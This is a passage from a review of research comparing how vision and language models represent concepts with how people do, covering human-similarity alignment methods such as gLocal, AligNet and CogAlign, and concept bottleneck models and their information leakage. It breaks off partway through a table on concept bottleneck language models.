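Here *n*ᵢ is the number of items in group *i*, and σᵢ² is their average squared distance from the group's centre. Complexity is how much information a group label gives about an item. It is zero if everything is in one group and largest if every item has its own group. Distortion is high if groups contain items that are far apart. Shani and colleagues set β, the weight on distortion, to 1 and found that k-means groups nearly always scored better than people's categories.

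However, they measured the distances in the model's space, even when scoring the human categories. The four things from the invented network show why this matters. The network's closest pair is the robin and the bat, and the person's is the robin and the penguin. Suppose the network and the person each group their closest pair and put each of the other two things in a group of its own. Both groupings have a complexity of 1.5, so they differ only in distortion.

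| Pair grouped together | *L* using the network's distances | *L* using the person's distances |
|---|---|---|
| robin and bat | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| robin and penguin | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Each grouping does better when measured in the space it came from. The person's categories look inefficient in the first column only because the network places the penguin far from the robin. For a fixed number of groups, k-means searches for the division with the least distortion in the model's space, so people's categories could at best match the distortion of a perfect solution. They could still do better on complexity, which k-means doesn't optimize, so the method doesn't entirely determine the result. But much of the gap repeats the earlier finding that people and models group things differently, and doesn't show that people compress less.

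The score has other problems as a measure of efficiency. Multiplying all of a model's coordinates by ten would multiply the distortion by a hundred but leave the complexity unchanged, so setting β to 1 gives distortion a different weight in each model unless the vectors are first put on a common scale. Fixed word vectors also scored better than the vectors that models produce in context, although they matched human categories less well. Among 13 instruction-tuned models, the score had no significant correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (*r* = −0.20). Shani and colleagues describe their measures as one lens among many.

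A fairer test would score people's categories using distances derived from people's judgements. If those categories scored about as well as a model's groups do in the model's space, the supposed difference in strategy would disappear. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) starts from the view that human categories compress information efficiently. It reports that the same principle can produce human-like categories in language models, though some advanced models end up with simpler systems.

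### What text leaves out

Language models learn about most objects from descriptions, so we would expect them to know less about how things look and feel. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 words. Both models matched people closely on properties such as emotion, but less closely on those involving the senses or bodily movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Its gains were associated with its additional training on images and extended to related properties such as touch. This suggests that images help, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too.

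Vectors from another language model show a similar weakness. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used vectors derived from Llama 3 70B to predict people's odd-one-out choices for THINGS. The predictions remained below the noise ceiling, and the model differed from people on dimensions that depend on appearance. Part of this gap is hard to avoid because the people saw photographs, while the model had only words. For example, someone might pick a mug as the odd one out because it is bright red in the photograph, but the word "mug" doesn't indicate its color.

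However, training on images does not always make a model more human-like. In Studdiford and colleagues' comparison, models that had also learned from images were no more human-like than models trained only on text, and slightly less so after controlling for the models' other properties. This is weak evidence that images make models less human-like, because only a few of the 77 models had learned from them and the effect was barely significant, but it is a reason not to assume that adding images is enough to bring a model closer to people.

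Du and colleagues repeated the odd-one-out experiment with a language model, ChatGPT-3.5, and a model that also handles images, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Ramidi and Scharp report that Du and colleagues used SPoSE to turn each model's choices into 66 dimensions. People could easily interpret these dimensions, which included "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". The models' dimensions matched people's well, and also matched activity in brain regions that respond especially to faces and places. This is good evidence that the models' answers have a human-like structure, but weaker evidence that their internal representations do, because SPoSE uses only the answers and favours dimensions that people can name.

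Mahner and colleagues (2025) studied vision networks in a similar way, but used the networks' internal vectors to simulate the choices. They found that the networks relied more on visual dimensions, while people relied more on semantic ones, which concern what a thing is or what it is for. People still use both kinds. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* lists 66 human dimensions, including "food-related" and "transportation-related" but also "red", "tubular" and "circular or round". A network could therefore have every human dimension and still group a tomato with a red ball because it gives too much weight to colour and shape.

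### Why the studies seem to disagree

The choice of items explains some of the conflict. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models represent animals and food well, whereas Studdiford and colleagues found that language models match people less well on animals and food than on furniture and containers. To test animals, Muttenthaler and colleagues used triplets in which being an animal was the main thing that the two similar objects shared, so a model could answer many of them just by separating animals from everything else. Studdiford and colleagues compared the arrangement of items within each category, so a model that passed the first test could easily fail this one if it placed lions and other animals wrongly in relation to each other.

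Shani and colleagues' two main results differ for a similar reason. Dividing 1,049 items into categories mostly requires broad distinctions, such as between a bird and a chair, while ranking birds by typicality requires finer ones. A model that sorts items into categories well but ranks typicality poorly would therefore also do well on most random THINGS triplets.

Models can do well even on fine distinctions if researchers ask about them directly. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025, *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*) asked models that handle both images and text to rate how similar two photographs of rocks looked, on a scale from 1 to 9, for all 64,620 pairs of 360 photographs. They turned the ratings into a map with eight dimensions and aligned it with a map based on human judgements. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.93 for lightness, 0.91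 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for how red or green the rock was. A map with ten dimensions raised the last figure to 0.80, so GPT-4o's ratings did contain the information about colour. The alignment allowed each dimension to stretch or shrink, which makes a match easier to find.

Sanders and colleagues then used the maps in an exemplar model to predict how people who had learned ten categories of rock would classify 120 examples. GPT-4o's map predicted this better than a map built from people's own similarity ratings. However, the human map was noisy because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, while GPT-4o had rated every pair. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o's ratings capture how people see rocks better than people's own judgements do, but it does show that the structure in those ratings helps predict behaviour GPT-4o was not asked about.

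The same study illustrates how much results may depend on whether researchers use a model's answers or its internal activity. The models that gave ratings matched people best, followed by CLIP-style image encoders and then ordinary image classifiers. But for the encoders and classifiers, Sanders and colleagues used distances between internal vectors. They asked the rating models to judge visual similarity, so those models could ignore other information about the pictures. A distance between vectors reflects everything the vectors encode, relevant or not. Some of the ranking may therefore be due to the method instead of the models. Studdiford and colleagues' high scores for instruction-tuned models and Shani and colleagues' low correlations for typicality may differ partly for the same reason.

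A network can also give good answers while having a strange internal organisation. Kumar and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with small networks that draw pictures. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and the site bred new ones from the networks that had drawn them. Kumar and colleagues used standard training to make other networks draw the same pictures, with nearly identical results. But changing one weight in a Picbreeder network could alter a meaningful feature, such as how far a skull's mouth was open, while similar changes to the trained networks tended to distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network splits what should be one feature among unconnected parts, and entangled because features that should be independent affect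 one another.

They hypothesise that large models may have the same defect. But their networks are tiny and draw one picture each, whereas a language model has to use its concept of a bird in many different sentences, which may favour a single reusable representation. The Picbreeder networks also had an unusual history, since people had selected their ancestors over many generations. A causal test of the kind described earlier could check for the defect in a language model, but a map of the model's answers or the distances between its vectors would not be enough to settle the question.

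## Can training on human judgements or brain data reshape a model's representations?

When an image classifier groups a tomato with a red ball because it gives too much weight to colour and shape, the simplest fix is to reweight its features.

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, tried this on classifiers trained on ImageNet. They collected 120 photographs in each of six sets. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pictures within a set from 0 to 10, until every pair had ten ratings. Peterson and colleagues then modelled the similarity of pictures *i* and *j* as

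*s*ᵢⱼ = Σ *w*ₖ *f*ᵢₖ *f*ⱼₖ

Here *f*ᵢₖ is the *k*th number in the network's representation of picture *i*, and *w*ₖ is the weight on that number. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary dot product. A regression found the weights that best predicted people's ratings. It included a penalty on large weights because the best network, VGG, had 4,096 weights to adjust. The table gives the share of the variation in people's ratings that VGG explained.

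| Set | Reliability of people's ratings | Original | Reweighted, new pictures | Reweighted, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| cars | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| mixed | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

On new pairs, reweighting raised the average from 0.37 to 0.68, about as high as the ratings allow. But the pictures in those pairs had also appeared in other pairs during fitting. On new pictures the average was 0.49, so about 60% of the gain disappeared.

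Weights fitted to one set also failed on the others. Those fitted to fruits explained 14% of the variation for animals, far less than the original network did. Fitting the weights to all six sets at once worked better, and doubled the variation explained from 30% to 60%.

Peterson and colleagues also report that weights fitted to any five sets predicted the sixth about as well, explaining 53% to 63% of the variation. This would be strong evidence that the weights are general, but the scores may describe the five sets used for fitting instead of the sixth. Weights fitted without any fruit supposedly explained 63% of the variation for fruits, while weights fitted to fruits explained only 53%. The score is also lowest when animals, the easiest set to predict, are left out, and highest when fruits or vegetables are left out, as one would expect if it described the sets that remain.

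In a second experiment, which is easier to interpret, Peterson and colleagues applied the weights to 120 new pictures of each kind and divided the pictures into two, three or four groups according to the predicted similarities. People learning the groups by trial and error did better when the groups came from the reweighted network than from the original one. The weights therefore carried over to new pictures and to a task other than rating, but only within the same six sets.

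### Changing the large structure without losing the small

In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) fitted a full matrix of weights, *W*, to the odd-one-out judgements from THINGS. Such a matrix can mix a representation's dimensions as well as stretch them. They found that fitting it to the judgements alone damaged the rest of the representation. In a CLIP model, only 12.2% of 50,000 photographs kept the same nearest neighbour. Random triplets seldom contain two breeds of dog, so fitting the matrix to these judgements does almost nothing to keep a terrier apart from a poodle.

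Their solution, called gLocal (for "global" and "local"), looks for the matrix that minimises

(1 − α) · global loss + α · local loss + λ · ‖*W* − *cI*‖²

The global loss falls as the model gives more probability to the answers people chose. The local loss rises when the transformation changes which ImageNet photographs are close to one another. The last term penalises differences between *W* and *cI*, a matrix that scales the whole space evenly and so preserves its structure. α and λ set the relative weights of the three terms.

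With gLocal, 76.3% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour. Without the local loss, 73.7% still did, so most of the protection came from the last term. The table shows the results for one CLIP model.

| Test | Original | Fitted to judgements alone | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| odd-one-out accuracy on new THINGS objects | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| classification after five examples per class | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
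| spotting pictures that don't belong (50 is chance) | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

gLocal matched people as well as the cruder method did, and improved the model's performance on the other two tests instead of damaging one of them. Its benefits were largest when the classes were broad. On one test with 13 very general classes, the same model's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%, but on a test with 100 narrow classes it rose by less than a point. Two other CLIP models did slightly worse on narrow classes after the transformation.

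The gains seem to depend on the content of people's answers. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained on answers chosen to differ from people's, the transformation either changed nothing or made the model considerably worse. gLocal brought little benefit to networks trained only on ImageNet labels. The researchers suggest that these networks may lack the concepts people use to organise objects. That explanation fits the method, because a matrix can amplify a distinction that a network represents weakly but can't create one that is missing.

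### AligNet: training a teacher first

Researchers have mostly reweighted a model's existing features rather than retrained the whole network, because human judgements are scarce. Peterson and colleagues paid two cents for four ratings. At that price, ten ratings for every pair of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would cost about $41 billion. A few million judgements about 1,854 pictures are enough to fit a matrix of weights, but retraining a whole network on them risks teaching it little beyond those pictures.

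*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes AligNet, a way round this problem in which one model learns from people and then produces training data for other models. *Nature* published the work in November 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) presented it as a step towards more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems.

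The teacher is SigLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. The researchers fitted a matrix to its representations with the same kind of penalty as gLocal, but without the local loss. They first estimated how likely people were to give each of the three possible answers, then trained the teacher to match those probabilities instead of single answers. Its accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.

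They then used the teacher's representations to sort ImageNet's photographs into clusters. To make a triplet, they drew two photographs from one cluster and one from another, because three photographs drawn at random would usually show three unrelated things. They made ten million triplets and recorded the probability the teacher gave each answer. Using more triplets did not further improve performance on the tasks they tested.

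Finally, they fine-tuned other vision models, the students, to minimise

average of Σ *p* · log(*p*/*q*) + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for an answer, *q* is the student's, and the sum covers the three answers. The second term penalizes large changes in the student's parameters, θ, from their original values, θ₀. Unlike gLocal, this method can change every parameter in the network.

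Suppose the teacher gives the three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Ignoring the second term, a student that gives the same probabilities has a loss of zero. A student that gives 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 has a loss of 0.19. One that gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.59, even though it picks the same answer as the teacher. The students therefore learn how close a decision is as well as which answer to give.

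No person judged any of the ten million triplets, so the students learned about human judgement only through the teacher, which had learned from people's judgements of the 1,854 pictures in THINGS.

### Results at three levels of detail

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. They named the dataset Levels because it separates three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets show things from broadly different categories, and fine triplets show things from one category. Class-boundary triplets test whether people and models can tell where one category ends and another begins.

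| Kind of triplet | Agreement among people | Models before AligNet | Models after AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| coarse | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| fine | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| class boundary | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

The largest gain was on coarse triplets, where an ordinary image classifier had started barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. On Levels, Google's multimodal language models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision models had before AligNet, or slightly better. They did clearly worse than the students did after AligNet.

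After AligNet, the models agreed with people on coarse triplets more often than people agreed with one another. This is possible because the models were compared with the majority answer. If four of five people choose the same object, agreement among people on that triplet is 80%, but a model that chooses it too scores 100%. Scores above the human figure therefore mean that the models predict the typical answer well, not that they understand the objects better than people do.

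On fine triplets, most models improved by less, and the best one, DINOv1, scored 62.9% both before and after. Its training without labels had apparently already taught it as much about these distinctions as AligNet could. On class boundaries, some models started near or above the human figure, so they had little room to improve.

After training, the students' uncertainty also correlated more strongly with how long people took to respond to a triplet, a sign of its difficulty. The measure of uncertainty was how evenly a model spread its probability over the three answers. For coarse triplets, the correlation rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. The teacher had learned from estimates of how much people disagree, but not from response times, so this is good evidence that the match with people extends beyond the answers used in training.

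### What else improved

Before fine-tuning, one classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards it placed them near other animals. In general, pictures from the same basic-level category moved closer together, and those from different broad categories moved apart.

A model organised in this way should need fewer examples to learn a category such as "animal". The researchers tested four models on ten sets of pictures, giving each model one labelled example per class, and accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 comparisons. In the best case, DINOv2's accuracy on a set of pet pictures rose to 2.7 times its previous value. Accuracy also rose when the test pictures showed different members of a category from the training pictures. All four models improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs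 that models tend to misclassify but people find easier.

These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement comes from the human judgements. The student models also learned from SigLIP, already a strong model, and were trained on ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs, which may have helped because several of the tests use ImageNet categories. The human judgements do appear to explain at least why the models match people better. On pictures where an AligNet model disagreed with a baseline that lacked the human alignment, every participant agreed with the AligNet model more often.

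### Teaching language models the reasons

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* applies the idea to language models that also process images. Its method, CogAlign, trains a model to give a reason for each choice, using the 66 dimensions that SPoSE derived from people's judgements. For each triplet, the researchers remove one dimension at a time and recalculate the probability of the answer people gave. They treat the dimension whose removal changes this probability most as the reason for the choice. A language model then writes a short explanation based on that dimension.

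Some of the explanations are strained. In one published example, the odd one out among a corset, bacon and a piggy bank is the corset, and the reason is "food-related". The explanation links the piggy bank to food on the grounds that savings can buy bacon. The researchers used another AI model, Kimi K3, to check a sample of the explanations. By its ratings, 93% used the assigned dimension, but only 73% were factually correct, 70% were logically valid and 55% avoided forced associations.

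The researchers trained three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on 80,000 explained triplets, mixed with about 229,000 examples of other tasks. They then tested the models on 453,642 new triplets, for which the noise ceiling was 68.7%.

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, step by step | CogAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
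| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Much of the apparent gain comes from letting the model reason before it answers. When the untrained model also reasoned step by step, CogAlign's advantage was 3.4 points for the smallest model and only 0.8 for the largest. Training on explanations did seem to help. Qwen2.5-VL, an older model, scored 56.6% untrained, 56.2% after training on answers alone, and 59.3% after training on answers with explanations.

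The test is also less demanding than it looks, because its new triplets use the same 1,854 objects as the training triplets. Each object would have appeared about 130 times in training on average. gLocal reached about 60% on objects never used in fitting, though on a different test set.

The effect on general ability was mixed. All three models improved by three to four points on MMMU, a test of multimodal reasoning across many academic subjects. On MMBench, a broader test of visual skills, the smallest model lost 1.6 points, the middle one lost almost nothing and the largest lost 3.6. The smallest model's score on spatial relationships fell from 66.7% to 49.4%, while its score on the physical properties of objects rose from 67% to 75%. The additional 229,000 examples may have caused some of these gains and losses.

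### Comparing the result with the brain

The researchers also tested whether CogAlign had changed the models' internal representations as well as their answers. They used existing brain scans of people looking at photographs, showed the same photographs to a model before and after training, and used RSA to calculate how much its match with each small region of the brain had improved. They report significant improvements in all four people they examined, including in regions that respond especially to faces, bodies and places.

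However, before drawing their brain maps, the researchers replaced every negative change with a value close to zero because they considered these changes tiny and due to noise. The maps therefore can't show where the match got worse. Even if the changes were random, half positive and half negative, replacing the negative ones in this way would produce a positive average. If the significance test used the altered values, its result would mean little, and even a sound test would not show that the improvement was large.

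CogAlign uses brain data only as a check, and gLocal and AligNet don't use it at all. A designer could instead train a network on brain recordings, by rewarding it when its distances between pictures match those in some region of the brain, but the result would depend on the region. Peterson and colleagues cite a study by Marieke Mur and colleagues (2013) of the inferotemporal cortex, an area that helps people recognise objects. Activity there resembled activity in the same area of monkeys' brains more closely than it resembled people's similarity judgements. A network that reproduced this area perfectly might therefore still sort objects differently from the person whose brain it copied. Brain recordings are probably better for teaching a network how people see objects than how they classify them.

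### Similarity changes with context

gLocal and AligNet both give each picture one fixed position, but people's judgements of similarity shift with context. In Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, one example consists of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. Next to a picture of a deer, people see the canoe as the odd one out. A model that ignores the deer picks the dog, because the cart and the canoe are both vehicles. If people gave that answer next to a picture of a lorry, no fixed set of distances could be right both times.

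Born and colleagues let the context picture, *c*, adjust how the model compares the others:

*s*(*ij* | *c*) = *x*ᵢᵀ *A*(*c*) *x*ⱼ

A small network turns the context picture into the matrix *A*(*c*), which can strengthen some dimensions and weaken others. Suppose the first dimension stands for animals and the second for vehicles, so that the dog is at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the horse-drawn cart at (1, 1). Measured by an ordinary dot product, the cart's similarity to both the dog and the canoe is 1. If, with the deer as context, the matrix doubles the weight on animals and halves that on vehicles, the cart's similarity to the dog becomes 2 and its similarity to the canoe 0.5.

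They trained this on about a million triplets, and compared it with the same models without context.

| Vision model, already trained with AligNet | No further training | Fixed transformation | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT classifier | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context added about nine points, much more than another fixed transformation did. But Born and colleagues built the triplets in a way that favours models that use context. In the original experiment, people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues combined those two with a picture the person had not chosen, which they treated as the odd one out. The correct answer is therefore the picture least like the central one, which a model without context is not given. The results show that a model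 can learn to use context, but they probably exaggerate how much context matters in ordinary comparisons.

Context may also explain why Peterson and colleagues' weights for fruits failed on animals. Someone comparing only fruits can ignore that they are all food and focus on colour or size. A transformation fitted to random THINGS triplets averages over many such contexts, so it works best for the broad comparisons that dominate those triplets.

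### General structure or copied answers?

The models have learned more than the answers they were trained on. gLocal improved predictions for new objects, and it also brought a CLIP model closer to people in experiments where they arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. In two of these experiments, the model's correlation with people rose from about 0.36 to 0.64 in one and from about 0.36 to 0.73 in the other. AligNet's match with people's response times is even harder to explain as copying the training answers.

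But all this evidence concerns photographs, mostly of everyday objects. The failures on ImageNet-only networks also suggest that the training mainly changes how much weight a model gives to distinctions it already makes. AligNet could teach new distinctions, because it adjusts the whole network, but its results don't show that it does. Similarity scores also don't show how a model uses its new organisation. It may represent a lizard as more similar to other animals and still not infer that the lizard breathes.

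There is much less evidence for abstract and moral concepts. The closest of SPoSE's 66 dimensions are probably "valuable or precious" and "weapon-related or danger-related", and neither captures much about rights or promises. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* acknowledges that its method would need new data for such concepts, and suggests collecting odd-one-out judgements about social or moral situations. It also cites Garcia and Isik (2026), who brought video models closer to human social perception by training them on people's judgements of social similarity. That extends the approach beyond objects, but recognising that two people are arguing is easier than deciding which of them is in the right.

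Moral judgements would also make the choice of participants more important. Marti and colleagues found more versions of people's concepts of politicians than of animals, and moral concepts may divide people at least as much. Training on averaged judgements could then produce a concept that few people hold. Human judgements could also teach a model unwanted associations, such as stereotypes. Two of the 66 dimensions are "feminine (stereotypical)" and "masculine (stereotypical)", even though they came from questions about photographs of objects.

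Context would also matter more. Suppose the three items are a broken promise, a lie and an honest mistake that costs someone money. Someone thinking about blame would probably pick the mistake as the odd one out, while someone thinking about compensation might pick the lie, if it did no harm. A model trained on both answers without knowing which question each person had in mind would learn to treat the case as uncertain, even though each person may have been quite sure.

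## Can human concepts be built into a model as named components?

Training on similarity judgements can rearrange a model's representations, but it doesn't show which of the model's numbers, if any, stands for a beak or a wing. A designer can assign these meanings by giving the model one unit for each concept on a list and computing its answer only from those units. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed how to do this with almost any neural network. Earlier versions of the idea had lost favour because ordinary networks, which go straight from picture to answer, became more accurate.

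A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, *g*, turns an input *x*, such as a photograph, into a score for each named concept. The second, *f*, receives only those scores and produces the answer, so the model as a whole computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). Every training example needs a label for each concept as well as the right answer. In joint training, both parts learn together to minimise

answer loss + λ · (sum of the concept losses)

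The answer loss is small when the model names the right bird, and each concept loss is small when the score for that concept matches its label. If λ is zero, the units can stand for anything and the model is an ordinary network. A larger λ gives accurate concept scores more weight in training relative to accurate answers.

Engineers can also train the parts separately. In sequential training, *g* learns the concepts first, and *f* then learns to answer from *g*'s scores. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels and receives *g*'s imperfect scores only once the model is in use.

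### Correcting one score

Suppose a model distinguishes three birds using three concepts. Its second part is linear, so it multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds the results. The weights in this example are invented.

| Bird | Black wings | Yellow beak | Webbed feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| crow | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| blackbird | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| mallard | −2 | 2 | 4 |

Someone photographs a blackbird with its beak in shadow. The first part of the model scores black wings at 0.9, a yellow beak at 0.2 and webbed feet at 0.1. The crow's total is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.1, or 1.9, which is the highest of the three totals. A birdwatcher who can see that the beak is yellow then changes the yellow-beak score from 0.2 to 1.

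| Bird | Total from the model's scores | Total after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| crow | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| blackbird | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| mallard | −1.0 | 0.6 |

With the softmax formula, the model's probability for a blackbird rises from 34% to 94%. The birdwatcher didn't have to know the species or retrain the model. She can also see that the model was wrong because the beak score alone lowered the blackbird's total by 2.4 points and raised the crow's by the same amount.

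Koh and colleagues tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts, and on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The X-ray models graded arthritis from 0 to 3.

| Model | Birds misidentified | Typical error in X-ray grade |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| bottleneck, joint training | 19.9% | 0.418 |
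| bottleneck, sequential training | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| bottleneck, independent training | 24.0% | 0.435 |

The bottleneck made bird identification worse but slightly improved the grading of X-rays. One of Koh and colleagues' proofs suggests how it can help. They consider a simple linear case in which the concepts contain everything that matters for the answer, and compare how far each model's error exceeds the lowest possible error. With plenty of data, the bottleneck's excess is at most this fraction of the ordinary model's:

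[(*k*/*d*) · σ*Y*² + σ*C*²] / [σ*Y*² + σ*C*²]

Here *k* is the number of concepts, *d* is the number of input dimensions, and σ*Y*² and σ*C*² measure the noise in the answers and in the concept labels. With ten concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and concept labels a tenth as noisy as the answers, the fraction is 0.1. If the concept labels are as noisy as the answers, it rises to about 0.5. So a short list of concepts with reliable labels can make learning easier, as long as the list is complete.

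Replacing the predicted values of just two of the ten X-ray concepts with the true ones reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came from the dataset, not from a radiologist, and the bird version of the test assumed that experts never misjudge an attribute. The independently trained models gained most when all the concepts were corrected, because their second part had learned from true values. But in a joint X-ray model with λ set to 0.01, supplying true concept values made the grades slightly less accurate.

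### A unit can carry more than its name

Correcting a concept score can make a model's answer wrong if the answer depends on other information in the score. Suppose a jointly trained model must tell crows from blackbirds using only one concept, "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the concept doesn't distinguish them. But training could settle on a score of 0.91 for crows and 0.95 for blackbirds, with a rule that anything above 0.93 is a blackbird. Every answer would then be right, and with the usual concept loss, −log of the score, and λ at 0.01, the penalty for these scores would be less than 0.001 per picture. If someone corrected a crow's score to 1, however, the model would call it a blackbird.

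Someone reading the scores would learn only that both birds have black wings. If they raised a crow's score to 1 to confirm that its wings are black, the model would classify it as a blackbird. Researchers call this problem leakage.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found signs of leakage by training X-ray models with a single concept each. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept. Models given the true value of the same concept had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, so the learned scores must have carried information beyond the concept. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, little better than the best one-concept model.

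Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture most affected each score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, even in the independently trained model. The team warns that existing mapping methods may be poorly suited to this. Another possible explanation is that a network could get "wing pattern" right by recognising the species from its head, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, by majority vote.

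Sequential training does not prevent leakage, even though the first part finishes learning before the answers are used. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", from handwritten digits, after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network, using only the first network's two concept scores, still told odd from even 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

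A concept's score reflects how close an input comes to qualifying, as well as whether it qualifies. A 9 written with an open top looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it would probably get a higher score for "is a 4", even though neither digit is a 4. A second network can use these differences to identify the digit. This extra information can mislead people about the world as well as about the model. Mahinpei and colleagues describe a unit named "increased tremors" that predicts Parkinson's disease well. A doctor might conclude that tremors are a strong sign of the disease, when the prediction rests on other information in the same score.

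### Closing the leak, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, which produces what researchers call hard concepts. Rounding would make the crow's wings and the blackbird's wings identical in the example above. It also discards justified uncertainty, such as a score of 0.5 for a beak in deep shadow, and can greatly reduce accuracy. On one artificial dataset in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), average accuracy was 99.5% with graded scores and 48.6% with hard ones. Rounding also doesn't stop leakage completely if there are enough concepts, because even ten yes-or-no answers can divide pictures into 1,024 groups. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, chosen at random, captured a surprising amount of information about the digits.

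If the model leaks because the list lacks something it needs, designers can add a side channel, an unlabelled route from the input to the answer. Koh and colleagues noted that if the side channel also carries information about the beak, correcting the beak score may no longer change the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues found that adding an unlabelled unit doesn't reliably prevent leakage. Their task was to say whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had labels for only two of them. They scored models by how often a random "yes" case ranked above a random "no" case. A network given the true values of the two labelled concepts scored 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with two units scored 0.999, so the units named after those concepts also carried information about the third number. When they added an unlabelled third unit, it did not consistently learn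 the missing concept and sometimes carried information about the labelled ones.

Designers can try to keep the channels separate by adding a penalty. Concept whitening, for example, removes correlations between units, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If *x* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then *x* and *x*² are uncorrelated, even though *x* determines *x*². When Mahinpei and colleagues tested whitening, they could still predict each concept from the units assigned to the others.

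*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a penalty on leakage, the information a unit carries beyond its concept. Its "minimal" models predict each concept from its unit and also predict the unit's value from the concept. If two birds both have black wings, that label can't predict that one scores 0.91 and the other 0.95, so training would push the two scores together. This would probably reduce accuracy whenever the concept list is incomplete, because the leaked information was helping. A strict version would also penalize giving a blurred wing a lower score.

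Concept embedding models, which Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, represent each concept with a vector instead of one number. For example, the model learns one vector for the presence of a yellow beak and another for its absence, and mixes them according to the probability that the beak is yellow. A birdwatcher can still correct the model by setting that probability to 1. The vectors leave much more room for information missing from the list of concepts. This can protect accuracy, but it also means that a concept's name describes less of what its vector contains. Mahinpei and colleagues saw a similar problem in whitened models, where a single summary number seemed to represent only one concept while the larger representation it summarized held information about others.

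Researchers still disagree about how much information leakage to prevent, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) indicates. The answer probably depends on how the named concepts will be used. Leakage may be acceptable if the user only wants a correct diagnosis, but it isn't if they must justify the diagnosis to a patient.

### Named concepts in language models

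Labelling 112 attributes of birds by hand is tedious, and labelling every concept in a large collection of text that way would be impossible. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) used other models to choose and label the concepts. To build a classifier of restaurant reviews, they asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of positive and negative reviews. They then scored each review by its similarity to each concept, using a sentence-embedding model, which turns text into vectors. A bottleneck on top of RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, learned to reproduce these scores, and a linear layer used its output to classify the review as positive or negative.

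| Task | Number of concepts | Ordinary model | Bottleneck | Bottleneck without label correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
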